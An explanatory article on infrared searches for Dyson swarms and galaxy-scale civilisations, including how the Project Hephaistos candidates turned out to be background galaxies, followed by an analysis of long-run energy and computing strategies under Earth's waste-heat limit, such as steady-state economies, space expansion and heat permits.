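Rubble from colliding asteroids and comets forms a debris disk around a star. Astronomers describe both these disks and swarms of orbiting solar collectors by the share of starlight they absorb and their temperature, so a few brightness measurements can't tell a disk from a swarm.

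Other observations can distinguish waste heat from dust. Dust grains leave marks in the spectrum, such as the absorption band of silicates, while a Dyson swarm's spectrum should be smooth, according to *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026). Most dust in galaxies is also much colder than 300 kelvins, so a dusty galaxy shines far more strongly at longer infrared wavelengths. Galaxies that are bright in the infrared are normally bright in radio too, but waste heat should have no radio counterpart, according to *The application of the Mid-IR radio correlation to the Ĝ sample* (2015).

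### Searches among galaxies

The largest search of galaxies used WISE, a NASA satellite that mapped the whole sky in 2010 at four infrared wavelengths from 3.4 to 22 micrometres. The third paper of *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, from 2015, selected objects that appeared as more than points in WISE's images. The researchers removed false detections, partly by looking at tens of thousands of images, and kept the 563 reddest objects.

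To set a limit, they estimated that about 100,000 galaxies were large enough to have entered the sample if they had been bright in the infrared. None had infrared light consistent with a civilisation using more than 85% of the galaxy's starlight. Fifty had infrared light consistent with more than 50%, though all of these are probably dusty galaxies forming many stars. The calculation counts all the infrared light from dust as waste heat, so the true values must be lower. If the energy came from a source other than starlight, the 85% limit would rise to 5.7 times the galaxy's starlight.

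A search of 100,000 galaxies found no civilisation that had taken over most of its galaxy. This means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 galaxies contain one. The result is strong, but it doesn't rule out smaller civilisations, because one that used 10% of its galaxy's starlight would look like ordinary dust.

Other searches have looked for missing starlight. A spiral galaxy's rotation speed predicts its brightness, so a galaxy full of swarms should look too dim for its speed. In 1999 James Annis found no such galaxy among 163. *Extragalactic SETI* (2015) found 11 disk galaxies with no more than a quarter of the expected brightness, but none was a strong candidate on closer inspection. It concludes that at most about 0.3% of disk galaxies contain civilisations that block that much starlight. Chen and Garrett (2021), in *Searching for Kardashev Type III civilisations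 from High q-Value Sources*, applied the radio test and singled out four galaxies, two of them little studied.

### Project Hephaistos

Searches among stars began with IRAS, an infrared satellite launched in 1983. Richard Carrigan examined the spectra of 11,000 of its sources and found only a few weak candidates, most of which looked like dusty stars. Jun Jugaku and Shiro Nishimura found no nearly complete swarm of energy collectors around 365 Sun-like stars within about 80 light-years.

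Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden, combines WISE data with distances from the European satellite Gaia. For its first paper, published in 2022, the project counted the stars with excess infrared light in a sample of more than 100 million. In the most favourable case, at most about 1 star in 100,000 could have a swarm of the kind considered. If that limit held throughout the Milky Way, up to a million of its 100 billion stars could still have swarms.

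In the second *Project Hephaistos* paper, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) started with about 5 million stars within 1,000 light-years. WISE had detected around 320,000 of them at both 12 and 22 micrometres. The team compared these with 220,745 model swarms that covered at least 10% of a star and had temperatures of 100 to 700 kelvins. About 11,000 stars fitted a model well. After removing stars in dusty nebulae, young or variable stars, weak detections and images with overlapping objects, the team had seven candidates, all red dwarfs.

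### What the candidates turned out to be

The seven stars attracted attention because red dwarfs rarely have warm dust. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, added three similar stars with weaker infrared detections and found that all ten were ordinary red dwarfs. The five with new spectra showed none of the usual signs of youth, so dust left over from their formation was an unlikely explanation.

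Distant galaxies behind the stars soon became the main suspected source of the infrared light. WISE blurs together objects less than about 6 arcseconds apart at 12 micrometres, and 12 arcseconds apart at 22. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) A galaxy whose centre is hidden by dust can be invisible to ordinary telescopes yet outshine a red dwarf at these wavelengths. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, found radio sources close to three of the seven stars, A, B and G. Red dwarfs seldom emit detectable radio waves, but the black holes at the centres of galaxies often do. Sharper radio images then showed that the source near G was such a galaxy.

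Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope settled two more cases in 2025. *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reports a galaxy about 1 arcsecond from each of candidates D and E. D's star supplied about 80% of the light at 5.6 micrometres but only 2% at 15. A swarm or debris disk around either star would have been less than 0.01 arcseconds wide, far too small to appear as a separate object.

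Ren, Garrett and colleagues checked the other nine stars in older images, looking for faint neighbours and measuring whether the infrared light was centred on each star (*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, 2026). The table combines these results with the swarm that best fitted each star.

| Candidate | Swarm temperature (K) | Starlight absorbed | Result of follow-up |
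|---|---|---|---|
| A | 138 | 8% | radio source nearby, probably a galaxy |
| B | 275 | 7% | contaminated by a radio source |
| C | 187 | 14% | contaminated by an object 3.5 arcseconds away |
| D | 178 | 16% | galaxy about 1 arcsecond away |
| E | 180 | 8% | galaxy about 1 arcsecond away |
| F | 176 | 17% | no clear sign of contamination |
| G | 100 | 13% | galaxy more than 5 arcseconds away |
| H | 130 | 10% | marginal signs of contamination |
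| I | 99 | 15% | no clear sign of contamination |
| J | 114 | 6% | marginal signs of contamination |

Stars F and I are the only ones without any sign of a background galaxy, but this is weak evidence that there is none behind them, because the same check of older images had found no clear sign for D or E either.

Suazo and colleagues had considered background galaxies and expected them to affect only a few candidates. They estimated that a suitable galaxy lies within 3.25 arcseconds of about 12 stars in every million, and applied this rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at both long wavelengths, which gives two or three chance alignments. But WISE may have detected some of those stars at these wavelengths only because a galaxy lay behind them. Applying the rate to all 5 million stars gives 60 alignments. Zackrisson and colleagues consider this too high, because other steps in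 the search would have rejected many of the galaxies, but seven chance alignments would no longer be surprising.

*An unresolved extreme warm infrared excess toward a nearby low-mass star* (Torlakcik, 2026) describes another candidate from a newer search, a red dwarf about 410 light-years away, picked out from 20.8 million stars. At 12 micrometres it is 4.65 times as bright as expected. A source at 300 to 350 kelvins that gives off 2.2% of the star's power would explain this, and the formula above gives almost the same brightness. The light is centred on the star, but WISE couldn't distinguish it from the light of a galaxy 0.1 or 0.2 arcseconds away. Torlakcik considers warm dust plausible and says the data do not support an artificial origin. Given the Hephaistos results, a hidden galaxy or dust is a much more likely explanation.

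### The sustainability solution to the Fermi paradox

The lack of visible civilisations is part of an older puzzle, the Fermi paradox. The astronomer Michael Hart calculated in 1975 that settlers moving outwards at a tenth of the speed of light would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. The Galaxy's disk is about 10 billion years old, so if spacefaring civilisations were common, one should have reached Earth long ago. Hart concluded from the absence of visitors that we are alone.

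Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, reply that Hart assumed rapid growth. On Earth, populations that grew exponentially have eventually run short of resources and then either slowed their growth or collapsed. If the same happens elsewhere, the evidence rules out only civilisations that keep growing exponentially. Others may exist that grow slowly, or that once spread widely and collapsed.

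Mullan and Haqq-Misra connect this idea to the heat limit, which other civilisations may also face, and call the sustainability solution "a compelling possibility". *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) discusses a related idea, "asymptotic burnout", in which a growing civilisation meets one crisis after another until it collapses or gives up growth.

The solution must assume more than an end to exponential growth. Hart's settlers don't multiply exponentially for long either, because their frontier moves at a constant speed, but they still fill the Galaxy. The solution explains why nobody has reached us only if expansion was extremely slow or stopped. A civilisation that set out from the far side of the Galaxy a billion years ago would have arrived by now if its frontier had advanced at an average of 22 kilometres a second, not much faster than the Voyager 1 spacecraft.

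The heat limit alone is not enough to support that premise. It stops growth on a planet's surface, but a civilisation could build its energy collectors in space, where they would not heat the planet much. If civilisations are common, almost every one has to stop growing, since a single exception could fill the Galaxy.

*Kardashev's Conundrum* argues that six decades of energy data contradict endless exponential growth, and links this to the absence of visible Type II civilisations. The data show that growth on Earth has slowed, but sixty years on one planet are poor evidence about what happens elsewhere over thousands of years.

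Scenarios for Earth's future make slower growth at least plausible. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) describes ten imagined versions of Earth a thousand years from now. Energy use is still growing in four of them, and only one has a growth rate close to the 1% a year that Kardashev assumed. A companion paper, *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024), finds that in all ten, people use less energy than the sunlight available in the region they occupy. It suggests that a society could spread through space without using much more energy. The scenarios are carefully built, but because they are invented, they can only show what is possible.

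### Other explanations

The simplest explanation is that there are few or no other civilisations. Life may rarely begin, or rarely develop technology. This explanation accounts for all the null results without assuming anything about how civilisations behave. Infrared searches cannot distinguish it from the sustainability solution.

A second possibility is that civilisations exist but don't need a star's worth of power. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) proposes "mundanity", the idea that technology elsewhere is not vastly more advanced than ours. Efficiency would help hide a civilisation only if it reduced energy use.

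A civilisation could also emit its heat at temperatures too low for WISE to detect. This would require enormous radiators, which makes it unattractive for most purposes, but less so for computing, because under the Landauer limit a computer at 29 kelvins could erase ten times as many bits per joule as one at 290. Alternatively, a civilisation could send energy away as radio waves or laser light, but by the Carnot limit a swarm at 290 kelvins around a Sun-like star would still have to release at least 5% of the energy it collected as heat. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026) adds that a civilisation might deliberately disguise itself as a natural object.

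Swarms might also be short-lived. *Ground to Dust* (2025) describes how collectors begin to collide once nobody steers them. Each collision produces hundreds of fragments that destroy other collectors, until only dust remains. *Dust to Dust* (2026) calculates that a dense swarm on random orbits would start destroying itself at once, while a sparse one around a Sun-like star might last about a million years. Astronomers would therefore see a dense swarm only while its builders maintained it.

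Finally, the searches may have been too limited. The 5 million stars that Hephaistos started with are about 0.005% of a galaxy of 100 billion, and the search was designed to find swarms that cover at least a tenth of their star. This objection is weaker for the galaxy survey, which would have detected a civilisation in any of 100,000 galaxies if it used nearly all of its galaxy's light.

### Detectable civilisations and Earth's heat limit

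The searches can detect only civilisations that use far more energy than could be used on Earth without overheating its surface. A red dwarf like the Hephaistos candidates gives off about 3% of the Sun's power. A swarm that captured a tenth of this would use 10²⁴ watts, which is 36 doublings above humanity's present energy use. Direct heating of the Earth would become dangerous after five to ten doublings.

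Suppose every star within 1,000 light-years had a planet like ours, whose inhabitants had stopped increasing their energy use once waste heat had warmed the planet by 12 K. Each civilisation would use about 2 × 10¹⁶ watts, some 50 million times too little for Hephaistos to detect. The survey would give the same result if half of them had stopped much earlier, or if none had ever existed. It therefore provides almost no evidence about how much heat a planet can withstand, or about what usually happens to a civilisation that approaches the limit.

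The null results make it less likely that technological civilisations are common and also usually grow until they use most of a star's or galaxy's light. Haqq-Misra and Baum accept that the missing civilisations make it somewhat more probable that humanity must stop growing to avoid collapse, but they don't treat this as proof. The limit to growth might lie beyond the planet, perhaps at the scale of a whole solar system, or endless growth might be possible even though nobody has achieved it. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025) adds that technology elsewhere may have little in common with ours, which weakens the inference in both directions.

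## Long-run strategies for energy and computing under a heat limit

Searches for other civilisations give little guidance on how people should respond to the heat limit. The other evidence on strategy is made up of imagined futures and arguments, which are weaker evidence than measurements or climate simulations.

### Ten scenarios for the year 3000

Most forecasts of energy use over a thousand years extend a growth rate. Jacob Haqq-Misra and colleagues tried a more systematic method in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, describing the future by eight features. Three concern society, such as whether resources are scarce and how many people hold power. Five concern technology, such as how far it has spread from Earth and whether anyone plans its development. Choosing one value for each feature gives 5,760 combinations.

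The researchers then removed combinations that contradict themselves, such as a single ruler over a society without hierarchy. Anthropic's AI model Claude drafted arguments for and against each pair of values, and the researchers corrected its mistakes and made the final judgements. Merging similar cases left ten scenarios. The researchers worked out each scenario's population and assumed that every person would use 75 gigajoules a year.

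| Scenario | Population | Energy use (TW) | Growth per year | Farthest reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | 400 million | 1 | none | Earth |
| Restoration | 4 billion | 10 | none | Earth |
| Golden Age | 10 billion | 25 | none | Neptune |
| Ouroboros | 30 billion | 60 | rises and collapses | Moon |
| Big Brother is Watching | 30 billion | 60 | 0.12% | Neptune |
| Out of Eden | 30 billion | 60 | none | edge of the Solar System |
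| Transhumanism | 40 billion | 100 | none | Kuiper Belt |
| Wild West | 100 billion | 250 | 0.26% | asteroid belt |
| Sword of Damocles | 200 billion | 600 | 0.35% | Kuiper Belt |
| Deus Ex Machina | 200 trillion | 320,000 | 0.98% | edge of the Solar System |

Five scenarios have no growth in energy use, but two of them, Living with the Land and Restoration, reached that state through a collapse. The researchers warn against reading such counts as probabilities and say that another team could build different worlds from the same starting points.

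In nine of the ten scenarios, direct heating would be about 1 K at most, even if people used all their energy on Earth. This result depends heavily on the assumed energy use of 75 gigajoules per person per year, or 2,400 watts. At the present American level of 9,300 watts, Wild West would need 930 terawatts and Sword of Damocles 1,860, enough to warm the Earth by 1.5 K and 3 K respectively. Because energy use per person is fixed, all the growth in these scenarios comes from population, so they can't show whether demand per person or per machine would become far higher.

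In Deus Ex Machina, AI drives the rapid growth. A civilisation of machines builds across the other planets and leaves the Earth to humans, so it releases almost none of its heat on Earth.

Balbi and Lingam describe three paths for a growing technological species: collapse, an end to growth, and expansion into space. Three of the ten scenarios follow none of these, because their energy use keeps growing slowly. At 0.35% a year, energy use doubles every 200 years, so five doublings take a thousand years. Slow growth therefore postpones the choice among these paths for so long that no present institution could plan for it.

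### Comparing the options

The next table shows how many more times energy use, or the services people get from it, could double for the same warming. The baseline is about 620 terawatts, the energy use at which direct heating would warm the Earth by 1 K, including feedbacks.

| Option | Doublings gained | Main side effects | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less heat per service | up to 1.6 from ending conversion losses; up to 17 for computing | cheaper services encourage more use | under way, and fastest in computing |
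| Solar power on the ground | about 2, if the land is available | changes in wind and rainfall at very large scale | in wide use |
| Blocking sunlight | about 2 with aerosols; about 5 with a shade that blocks 18% | dimmer light, and sudden warming if it fails | aerosols untested at scale; shades exist only as designs |
| Computing in space | 2 to 5 with satellites launched from Earth | launch pollution, and returned heat from low orbits | small test satellites |
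| Stopping growth | none needed | less room for poor countries to catch up if it happens too soon | American energy use has been flat for 30 years, without a plan |

Some of these gains add up. For example, a more efficient chip in orbit benefits from both the first and fourth options. But solar power and a sunshade work against each other.

The first option would help much less outside computing. According to *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, bulk industrial processes already use fairly close to the minimum energy that chemistry allows. For most materials, that minimum is between a few and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram. Running factories directly on electricity would close much of the remaining gap. After that, making twice as much metal would take nearly twice as much energy.

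### The case for a steady state

Some economists want a steady-state economy, which stops growing physically but can still improve. Murphy points out that Adam Smith and John Stuart Mill already saw growth as temporary. The best argument for ending growth deliberately is that an unplanned end would be worse. Pensions, mortgages and bank loans are all based on an expectation of growth, and Murphy fears that a panicked retreat from growth would cause unnecessary suffering.

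He also warns that any delay between cause and effect leads to overshoot. Because the ocean warms slowly, people who waited until they had measured 1 K of direct heating would probably have committed the planet to about 1.7 K.

Murphy allows for a little economic growth after physical growth ends. In one illustration, half of the economy needs few physical resources at that point, and this share can rise to at most three quarters. Total output then doubles once and stops growing, which takes 30 years at 2.3% a year. Murphy chose the three-quarters limit arbitrarily, and the economists' objections to his price argument apply here too.

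The heat limit is a weak reason to stop growth in energy use now. Energy use could grow thirtyfold before direct heating reached 1 K, and ten billion people using energy at the American rate would need only 93 terawatts. The case for ending growth this century has to rest on other reasons, such as damage to ecosystems, which Murphy considers more pressing.

A more practical objection is that restraint may not last. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview about economies in which machines build more machines, argues that competition makes low growth unstable. If one country holds back, its rivals gain the industrial output that military power depends on. Naudé (2023), in *Melancholy Hues*, argues that neither green growth nor degrowth (a planned reduction in output) will stop humanity from overshooting the planet's limits, and that societal collapse is inevitable. "Inevitable"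 is too strong, at least for energy, since American energy use has levelled off without a collapse, though not by design.

### The case for expansion into space

Advocates of expansion can reply that the heat limit applies to one planet's surface. People could keep using 93 terawatts on Earth for homes, transport and industry, far below the 1 K limit, and let energy use grow elsewhere. The second paper called *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* suggests that direct heating might itself lead a civilisation to expand beyond its planet, because a larger territory makes heat easier to shed.

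The main objection is the amount of equipment this takes. If energy use on Earth has reached 620 terawatts and all further growth has to happen in orbit, growth of 2% a year adds 12.4 terawatts in the first year, 124 times SpaceX's goal of 100 gigawatts a year. Even at Musk's optimistic 10 kilograms per kilowatt, launching that much equipment would take about 830,000 Starship flights. At 15% growth, it would take more than six million. Builders would therefore have to start building factories in space long before energy use neared the limit.

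In the first part of *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, from March 2026, Zhu and Zhu called moving data centres off the planet the obvious long-term solution. A month later, they rejected low orbit because radiators work poorly in a vacuum and launches are expensive. The March paper is closer to the engineering evidence.

### Is the limit too remote to matter?

If energy use keeps growing at 1.4% a year, the rate of the latest decade, direct heating will take about 240 years to warm the Earth by 1 K. Few people 240 years ago, in 1785, could have made useful energy policy for today. Carbon dioxide is also a far larger and more immediate problem, and cutting emissions requires building a great deal of nuclear and solar power. A tax on waste heat now would mainly hinder that construction.

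In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reach a similar conclusion even for explosive growth. They consider it "very unlikely" that fundamental physical limits would prevent such growth this century, because the economy is too far from those limits. Their examples include the speed of light, the Landauer limit and the maximum energy a given volume can hold.

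They are right about the start of an explosion, but Earth's heat limit is much closer than most of the limits they list. If energy use grew by 30% a year from mid-century, it could cause dangerous heating before the century ended.

The heat limit is far off only if energy use keeps growing slowly. There is little reason to change energy policy today because of it, but it does justify watching for a sharp rise in the growth rate.

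### Scaling AI to remove other waste

Zhu and Zhu argue that people should keep scaling AI because it could prevent more heat than it releases. They think the largest waste comes from badly coordinated people rather than badly designed machines. The number of possible pairs of people in an organisation grows roughly with the square of its size, from 45 among ten people to 4,950 among a hundred, so managers spend a growing share of their effort keeping everyone informed. They also count failed plans, duplicated work and war as waste that AI could reduce.

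The first part of *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* describes four paths for total heat release:

| Path | What people do with the savings | Heat release |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy | make none, because AI never improves the economy | grows until it passes the planet's limit |
| Accelerationist | put all of them into more AI, and use the remaining room too | rises almost to the limit |
| Centrist | put them into more AI and more output | dips, then returns to today's level |
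| Environmentalist | keep a large part of them unspent | stays below today's level |

Zhu and Zhu favour the centrist path. They reject a permanent halt because a small, stagnant civilisation would be less able to survive a pandemic or an asteroid. They also think the accelerationist path leaves no margin for surprises.

The second part presents harsher versions of the four paths because of the 6.5-year countdown. It now calls only a "restorative" path viable, in which AI works exclusively on reducing heat and the greenhouse effect. That countdown measures greenhouse warming, so the original four paths are more useful for thinking about direct heat.

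Nobody has measured how much energy poor coordination wastes. If each joule of computing saved ten, as in one illustration, and data centres' power use grew by 15% a year, the savings would equal all other energy use after about 26 years. The energy saved per joule of computing would therefore have to fall long before then.

Even if AI halved all other energy use, computing growing at 15% a year would use up the savings in about 38 years. Zhu and Zhu expect markets to use whatever energy AI saves unless someone intervenes, so their case for scaling AI depends on a cap on heat.

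### Longtermist arguments that present growth must end

Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, have used a different argument to conclude that growth must end. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky supposes that the world economy grows by 2% a year for 8,200 years, which would make it 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The Milky Way probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

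Karnofsky argues that growth of a few percent a year feels normal because it has lasted for generations, but it is only a couple of centuries old and can't continue for as long as farming has existed. He expects stagnation, collapse or explosive growth, and complains that these possibilities rarely come up in public discussion.

The first two match Balbi and Lingam's list. An explosion, however, would only make the economy reach the limits sooner. Karnofsky calculates that an economy doubling every year could continue for at most about 250 years before it ran into the same problem with atoms. If its energy use stayed on Earth and doubled just as fast, direct heating would warm the planet by 1 K in five years.

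Karnofsky's *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* addresses an objection from many readers that creativity might keep raising the value of things without using more material. Kardashev's figure for the power available to a whole galaxy, 4 × 10³⁷ watts, is 2 × 10²⁴ times what people use now. To reach Karnofsky's total on that supply, creativity would have to increase the value people get from each joule by a factor of about 10⁴⁶.

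That seems absurd, but this is a judgement about what people could value. In a forum discussion of *This Can't Go On*, one participant objects that the argument rests on intuition. David Manheim points to his paper with Anders Sandberg, in which they argue on more fundamental grounds that value is finite too, because a physical being can distinguish only a finite number of outcomes.

Karnofsky's long-run conclusion is sound, but it doesn't favour an explosion over stagnation. He leans towards an explosion because economic growth has accelerated over thousands of years. But growth in energy use has been slowing for fifty years, which looks more like stagnation, unless AI reverses the slowdown.

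### Sharing a heat budget

If governments agreed to limit direct heating to 1 K, they would have to decide who may release heat once energy use approached 620 terawatts.

The obvious model for limiting heat is a carbon market, in which governments issue a fixed number of permits and companies trade them. A heat permit would limit the rate at which its holder releases heat, rather than the total amount, because released heat doesn't build up as carbon dioxide does. For the same reason, countries that industrialised early would owe less for their past heat than for their past carbon.

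The permits should count only heat that the Earth would not otherwise have received. The same budget then supports very different amounts of electricity.

| Source of electricity | Added heat per joule | Electricity from 620 TW of heat (TW) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear station | 3 | 210 |
| Solar power satellite | 1.2 | 520 |
| Data centre in low orbit, used there | up to 0.75 | 830 or more |
| Average solar farm | 0.6 | 1,000, more than the world's land can supply at present output |
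| Wind turbine | almost none | about 250, limited by the wind itself |

Each simple way of dividing the permits favours somebody. Equal shares would give each of ten billion people 62 kilowatts, almost seven times what an American uses now. Shares based on present energy use would give the United States about 15% of the permits for 4% of the world's people. Shares based on land would allow about 4 watts per square metre, which is a megawatt for every Canadian. The Netherlands already releases more than 3 watts per square metre and would soon run out of permits.

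Governments could enlarge the heat budget by removing greenhouse gases. Lowering carbon dioxide from about 425 parts per million to the pre-industrial 280 would allow another 1,200 terawatts of heat at the same temperature. That would roughly triple the budget, a gain of one and a half doublings. A carbon market and a heat market would therefore need a common unit, probably watts per square metre.

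Computing is the hardest energy use to keep within the heat limit because it could grow much faster than the rest. If data centres grew by 15% a year from today's 55 gigawatts and everything else grew by 2%, total use would reach the budget of 620 terawatts in about 66 years, compared with 171 years if all energy use grew by 2%. Computing would then take up 88% of the budget, although two thirds of the budget would still have been unused ten years earlier.

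If governments reserved 93 terawatts for everyone else, data centres would reach the limit of their own share only 14 months sooner than if they had the whole budget. The reservation would be much harder to introduce after data centres had started using those 93 terawatts, because they would then have to shut down machines.

An auction without a reservation would probably favour computing. Forethought estimates that a data centre on the ground costs about 86 cents for each kilowatt-hour it uses, mostly for chips. A heat charge of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would raise that cost by 12%, but a typical American household's electricity price by more than half. Governments could soften this by paying everyone an equal share of the auction income.

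Heat permits might also have few buyers. *The Kelvin Limit* suggests, only half seriously, that data centres could produce half of the world's output by 2050 and that one company would probably dominate the market. That company could hold most of the world's permits.

A cap would also need to stop countries from cheating. If a country with 1% of the permits increased its energy use by 15% a year while everyone else's stayed level, it would push the world 10% over the limit in 17 years. If its energy use doubled every year, the rate Forethought estimates for an economy of self-replicating machines, it would take three and a half years. The cheating country would keep all the extra output and share the warming with the world. But it would suffer more than its share of that warming, because the heat released by energy use causes the most warming on the continent where the energy is used. This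 gives countries a stronger reason to restrain themselves than they have with carbon dioxide.

Few people have proposed rules of this kind. Zhu and Zhu come closest, suggesting that total heat release should never exceed today's level, which is far stricter than the heat limit requires. They would also add AI's heat to the nine "planetary boundaries", the limits that environmental scientists have proposed for human pressure on the Earth.

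Existing rules deal with local problems. French nuclear stations have to reduce output when their cooling water would make a river too warm. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when existing ones used about 7% of its electricity. In 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts of new capacity to four operators, chosen partly for their efficiency. Singapore was rationing electricity rather than heat, but it had to choose between computing and other uses, as it would under a heat limit.

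### Growth at 2% and at 15%

Faster growth shortens both the time to reach the limit and the extra time each remedy provides. The table assumes that all energy use grows at the same rate and includes climate feedbacks, but not the ocean's delaying effect on warming.

| Growth per year | Years until 1 K | Years from 1 K to 3 K | Years gained by two doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 171 | 56 | 70 |
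| 5% | 70 | 23 | 28 |
| 10% | 36 | 12 | 15 |
| 15% | 24 | 8 | 10 |

If solar power allows energy use to double two more times before it reaches the heat limit, people have two generations to prepare the next step when growth is 2% a year, but when growth is 15% they have only about as long as it takes to plan and build a large nuclear station.

International agreements are slow by comparison. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still reached a record in 2024. Over 32 years, energy use would almost double at 2% annual growth and increase almost 90-fold at 15%. A heat treaty that took that long to work would be late but useful at 2% growth, while at 15% the Earth would reach the 3 K limit before the treaty had any effect.

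Governments could agree now on a cap that takes effect only when energy use passes some level, such as 100 terawatts, so it would not constrain today's energy policy. From that level, energy use would take 92 years to reach the 1 K limit at 2% annual growth, but only 13 years at 15%.

If computing caused the growth, total energy use would also give a late warning. If energy use grew by 15% a year in data centres and 2% elsewhere, the world total would be growing by only about 3% a year after 30 years and 5% after 40, when the 1 K limit would be 26 years away. A government that tracked data centres' electricity use separately could see the problem decades earlier.
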